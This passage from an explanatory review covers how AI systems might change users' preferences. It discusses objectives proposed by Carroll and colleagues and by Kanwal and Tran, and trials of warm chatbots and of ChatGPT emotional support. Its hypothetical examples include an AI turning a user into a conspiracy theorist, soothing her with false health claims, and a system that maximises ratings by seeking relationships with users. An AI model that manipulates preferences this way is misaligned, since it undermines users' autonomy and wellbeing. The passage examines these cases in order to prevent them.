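| 0.4, 0.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

The two options tie when the present self has a weight of about 0.58, so the choice between them depends on the weights, which the averaging doesn't supply. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, but they don't see how anyone would choose the weights in practice for a long series of decisions.

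They add that if a person resets the weights at every decision, even reasonable choices could produce inconsistent plans. Fernando might always give 0.7 to his self at the time and 0.3 to the other. He would sign today, but after he retired the same rule would give 3.8 to keeping the agreement and 7.2 to cancelling it, so he would cancel if he could. An assistant that followed this rule would set up the gift and later undo it, much as Alice plans to wait for June and then takes the reward in May. Fixing the weights once would prevent this, but somebody has to fix them, and if Fernando's present self does, it gains authority over the others.

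Carroll and colleagues also question whether the weights and the utilities are separate. When the original Bob gives his conversion a utility of −100, he may already have considered how much a converted Bob's happiness should matter. If the AI then applies a weight to the converted Bob, it could count the same judgement twice.

This objection seems less serious to me than the first in principle, since an interviewer could try to ask Bob the two questions separately.

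People may find it hard to say how much they dislike a future without also judging the person they would be in it.

### First impressions and a month of use

Developers rarely know how people will feel at every later moment. They usually train AI models on preferences that people express after a single interaction, so it matters whether people keep liking what they liked at first. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using relationship-seeking AI models that joke, simulate emotion, claim to have had experiences and gradually disclose more about themselves.

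The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model much smaller than the leading ones. They varied the vector's strength to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, to one version. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

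The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on a 0 to 100 scale, and SD means standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points |
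| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Participants gradually tired of the warmer versions and came to like the colder ones, so the warmer versions had less lasting appeal than first impressions suggested. The warmer versions also put people in a better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

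Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more but liking it less over the month, and they estimate that the warmer versions produced one extra case for every 23 people. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warmer versions had made no clear difference to their interest in AI companionship. This suggests that repeated use matters, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

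We can't learn much about a whole life from a month of short conversations, and the warmth itself did no measurable harm to wellbeing. But the results show how a sum of momentary ratings can mislead. Over the month, participants still rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable. An AI that maximised the total of those ratings would seek a relationship with its users, even though they would end the month no better off than users of a colder model and more inclined to look for AI companionship.

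## Which changes of preference an AI may cause

How Bob came to want conspiracy theories seems to be the worst part of turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and rules about when a person holds a preference don't address it. Many people would say that how a preference formed matters more than when someone holds it.

Parfit's distinction between a change of mind, a mere loss of desire and a corruption supports the same conclusion, but he drew it for people deciding how much weight to give their own past desires. An AI designer needs a rule about changes that the AI might cause.

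### Preferences about preferences

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) supplies some of the concepts for such a rule. It defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or unconscious, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. Habits, emotional reactions and goals all count. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and recommender systems do much the same with clicks. The broader definition lets a designer count an AI's effects on someone's moods and habits as preference changes, even if that person goes on choosing as before. The drawback is that almost anything an AI does will then change some preference.

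Their causal diagram links preference with behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Capability means a person's physical and psychological skills, including knowledge and willpower. Choice architecture is the environment in which people act, such as the order of items on a screen or the example other people set. The links run as follows:

- Choice architecture affects preference, behaviour and capability.
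- Capability affects behaviour and preference, because people tend to prefer what they find easy.
- Behaviour affects the other three. Practice builds skills, actions alter the surroundings, and people often come to like what they already do.
- Preference affects behaviour.

Suppose Alice's assistant lists a burger restaurant first whenever she is hungry. She orders from it more often, cooks less, finds cooking harder and ends up preferring burgers, although nobody tried to persuade her that they were better. Franklin and colleagues use this kind of loop to challenge a common defence of behavioural nudges, that nudges only influence what people do and leave every option open. If behaviour shapes preference, a nudge can also change what people want.

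The diagram doesn't separate good influence from bad, because cooking lessons would change Alice's tastes along the same arrows. Franklin and colleagues use two further kinds of preference to make that distinction. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, as when someone has racist instincts and wishes they didn't. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form or change. Alice may want to enjoy vegetables more and be happy for the assistant to teach her to cook them, but object to it frightening her with exaggerated health risks, even though both methods might give her the taste she wants.

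Meta-preferences also matter to proposals that an AI should serve idealised preferences, usually those a person would have with full information and time to reflect. Some people think their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, so they might reject that standard. But Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Alice mildly wishes she liked salad, that hardly entitles the assistant to change her diet.

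Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They collect several criteria for drawing the line:

- The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to hidden influences because they leave people unable to understand why they have the resulting preferences. This rules out induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.
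- The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice.
- Defenders of "libertarian paternalism" accept influence that helps people towards their existing goals without changing those goals.

These criteria can conflict. If the assistant openly gives Alice good arguments for abandoning her diet, it engages her reflection but changes her goal. If it quietly lists salads first, it serves her goal but bypasses her reflection. Franklin and colleagues do not settle such conflicts but call on society to develop legal and ethical frameworks for settling them.

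The EU's AI Act already bans some forms of manipulation by AI. Franklin and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of Article 5, which would have banned subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The EU adopted a wider ban in 2024, which has applied since February 2025. It also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. But the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban therefore protects decisions more than preferences. An AI could change someone's tastes by hidden means without breaching it, as long as no sufficiently harmful decision followed.

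One objection to relying on meta-preferences is that an AI can change those too. Once the assistant has soothed Alice, she may be glad that she no longer fusses about food, and she may also approve of how she changed. Relying on preferences about meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the AI might change those as well.

The economist David George (2001) has a partial reply, which Carroll and colleagues summarise. He argues that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that even when second-order preferences change too, we can still assess someone's welfare as long as the two levels do not change in tandem. This argument works for a smoker whose craving grows while his wish to be free of it stays the same. It is less reassuring for an AI that learns from approval, because users who regret their new tastes will probably rate it lower, which creates an incentive to change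 both levels in tandem. Developers could record people's meta-preferences before the AI has much effect on them, but that would again give the earlier self special authority.

### Approval before and after

Another way to guard against manufactured approval is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the nudged person is better off afterwards in their own judgement. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated the person into the preferences they now judge it by. He proposed that the person must also agree beforehand that the nudge would be beneficial.

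Bob's conversion passes the first test, because the converted Bob is pleased with it, but it fails the second. The same is true of soothing Alice out of her diet. The AI personal trainer's tired client, whom Carroll and colleagues call Diana, is harder to classify. She doesn't want to be nudged to exercise, but she is grateful once she has done it.

Carroll and colleagues note that Pettigrew's test could allow the nudge to Diana. He distinguishes what someone values at one moment from their overall judgement, which also gives some weight to what they value at other times, and his test requires only that they approve overall. Diana might dislike the nudge as she lies on the couch and still approve of it overall, because she cares about how she will feel in an hour. The original Bob presumably gives no weight to what his converted self would value. The test would then treat the two cases differently,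 but only once somebody has chosen the weights.

Carroll and colleagues extend the stricter test to an AI that acts many times by comparing it with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at any step. They say an AI influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states the person may go through. This includes side effects, so even an AI that acted at random could influence people.

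They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is the inaction policy and EU_θ is the expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A cognitive state θ is reachable if at least one policy could bring the person into it. Each possible self therefore judges the whole course of events, including the steps at which the person is in some other state, and each has a veto. Nobody has to put different selves on a common scale, because the test compares each self's score for the AI only with the same self's score for inaction.

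For Bob over two steps, the scores are:

| Policy | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | −200 |
| Show conspiracy theories at both steps | −200 | 200 |

The original Bob loses 110 each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, so any policy that ever shows him one fails the test. Only inaction passes, even though the converted Bob rates it at −200. Inaction always passes because it is the baseline against which the test compares every policy. The test protects each self from ending up worse off than under inaction, but it doesn't require the AI to make any self better off.

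Because Diana's scores match Bob's, the trainer has to leave her on the couch. A designer would need information that is not in the model to treat the two differently, perhaps about how each change works or whether it involves deception.

The test permits some influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can convince them to do either. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst, so both kinds of persuasion pass. Carroll and colleagues then look for a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. This rules out leaving Taylor stuck but doesn't settle which career the AI should promote. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking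 for a way to choose that isn't arbitrary, such as a rule that shares the gains fairly among the selves. Without such a rule, the AI may decide which person Taylor becomes. The test also allows the AI to lie to Taylor, unless one of Taylor's reward functions penalises lying.

Oddly, giving every reachable self a veto may also allow an AI to do less as it becomes more persuasive, even if it would never use most of the ways it could change someone. For example, an AI that could brainwash Alice into hating vegetables would make that version of her reachable, and that version could veto even harmless help with healthy cooking.

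### Staying close to what would have happened anyway

Two other objectives use inaction to decide which preferences count. The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the cognitive states the person would probably have been in if the AI had done nothing:

Σ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over every θ and from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

If Alice would have lost interest in her diet anyway, the AI takes account of that, so it is less likely to lock her into old preferences than an AI with the initial-reward objective. But it may still push a person into a life they would never have had otherwise. Without the AI, Derek would have stayed ambitious and never become a poet, so the AI judges every step by the preferences of his ambitious self. It therefore pushes him into a poet's life and keeps him there, however much he hates it.

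The constrained objective rules this out. It maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the probabilities of all sequences of cognitive states exactly as they would be under inaction. The best policies compare as follows:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry and keep pushing | Leave her alone | Show clickbait |
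| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Show real news |
| Unambiguous desirability with Pareto efficiency | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Show real news |

Taken literally, the constraint is extremely strict. Cognitive states include beliefs, so an assistant would usually violate the constraint by telling Alice her blood test results, even though she would probably want to know them.

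What counts as inaction can also be unclear. A recommender system has to show something, and researchers have compared such systems with a feed in date order, random recommendations and no platform at all. In the news example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing real news as inaction but admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the constrained objective would preserve the disillusionment it causes.

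The remaining one of the eight objectives they compare, privileged reward, scores everything by a single reward function that the designer considers correct, such as what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster. Someone has to choose that function, and even a good choice can fail in the same way as Derek's ambition.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but do not rule out a better ninth objective. They also observe that people help one another acceptably without a settled theory of changing selves, and they hope that AI systems can do the same. If no useful action passes the test of unambiguous desirability, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

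### Limits on how much a person may change

A designer could allow some influence and limit its size. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose two such limits. They choose a baseline policy π₀ and measure how far the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π differ from those under the baseline at each step t:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences alone, and d is some measure of distance. Δ(t) may not exceed δ_max at any step, and its sum over all steps may not exceed a total budget B. Kanwal and Tran call these limits part of a "meta-preference", but the designer sets them, so they need not match any meta-preference the user has.

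Kanwal and Tran mean their second limit to control how fast preferences change, but as formulated it controls only the gap from the baseline, so an AI could move someone the full permitted distance in one step.

The total budget also penalises lasting changes much more than brief ones. With B = 10 and δ_max = 1, a lasting shift of 0.5 would use up the budget in 20 steps, while a shift of 1 that wore off after five steps would use only half of it. So a lifelong love of music would be harder to permit than a short obsession. Because the formula compares averages, it might also register no change if an AI were equally likely to make Alice much more or much less anxious about her health.

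These problems look fixable, but justifying the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but leave the final choice open. Minimal intervention is attractive because it respects the path a person would have taken without the AI. But advertisers and other apps may have shaped that path, and Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline is inadequate where existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. If an addict asked an assistant to help him stop wanting a drug, giving that help might use up the assistant's budget.

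They also leave the size of the limits open. Caution is a natural justification for having limits, because developers can't reliably tell good influence from bad, and a limit reduces the damage when they are wrong. That would support tight limits for systems with millions of users or where changes are hard to reverse, and looser ones where people have asked to change. But a small change wouldn't be legitimate just because it fell within the limit. The limit measures only how far preferences move, so a small push towards conspiracy theories would count as much towards it as an equally small push away from them.

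Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including one against worsening factual errors that shape people's preferences. This constraint would stop the assistant from soothing Alice with false claims about her health, but it might still let it soothe her by changing the subject.

### What the evidence can show

Experiments can measure how much an AI changes people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues.

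| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups' preferences differed at the start, so the final percentages overstate the effect. After adjusting for initial preferences, the researchers found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Because they assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations changed what people said they preferred, though it doesn't show whom they later turned to. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

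The shift could be a change of mind based on experience, as people learned that AI was better at emotional conversations than they had thought. In two shorter experiments, the same team randomly assigned participants to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected, including those who had originally asked for a human.

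But in the month-long trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and validation can be sincere help or flattery. Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would choose. The answers don't show whether people wanted that choice to change or approved of how it changed, and even a larger effect wouldn't show whether the influence was legitimate.

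People's answers also change when no AI is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many years of life they would gain and how much they drank. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 decisions each over up to two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session.

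When a case was repeated, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's decisions in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the relationship was weak. Some people relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts.

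An AI should probably follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but Keswani and colleagues think the two are very hard to tell apart from records of choices alone. This is also a practical problem for any limit on influence. If Alice's answers vary this much without the assistant's influence, a developer needs many observations to detect a small push from it, and asking her questions may also help to form her views.

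Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people to explain their decisions. Explanations could help distinguish reflection from fatigue, since a tired participant may have little to say about why she changed her answer. They would be less reliable evidence that a change is legitimate, because Alice might explain her new taste for fast food with arguments she learned from the assistant.
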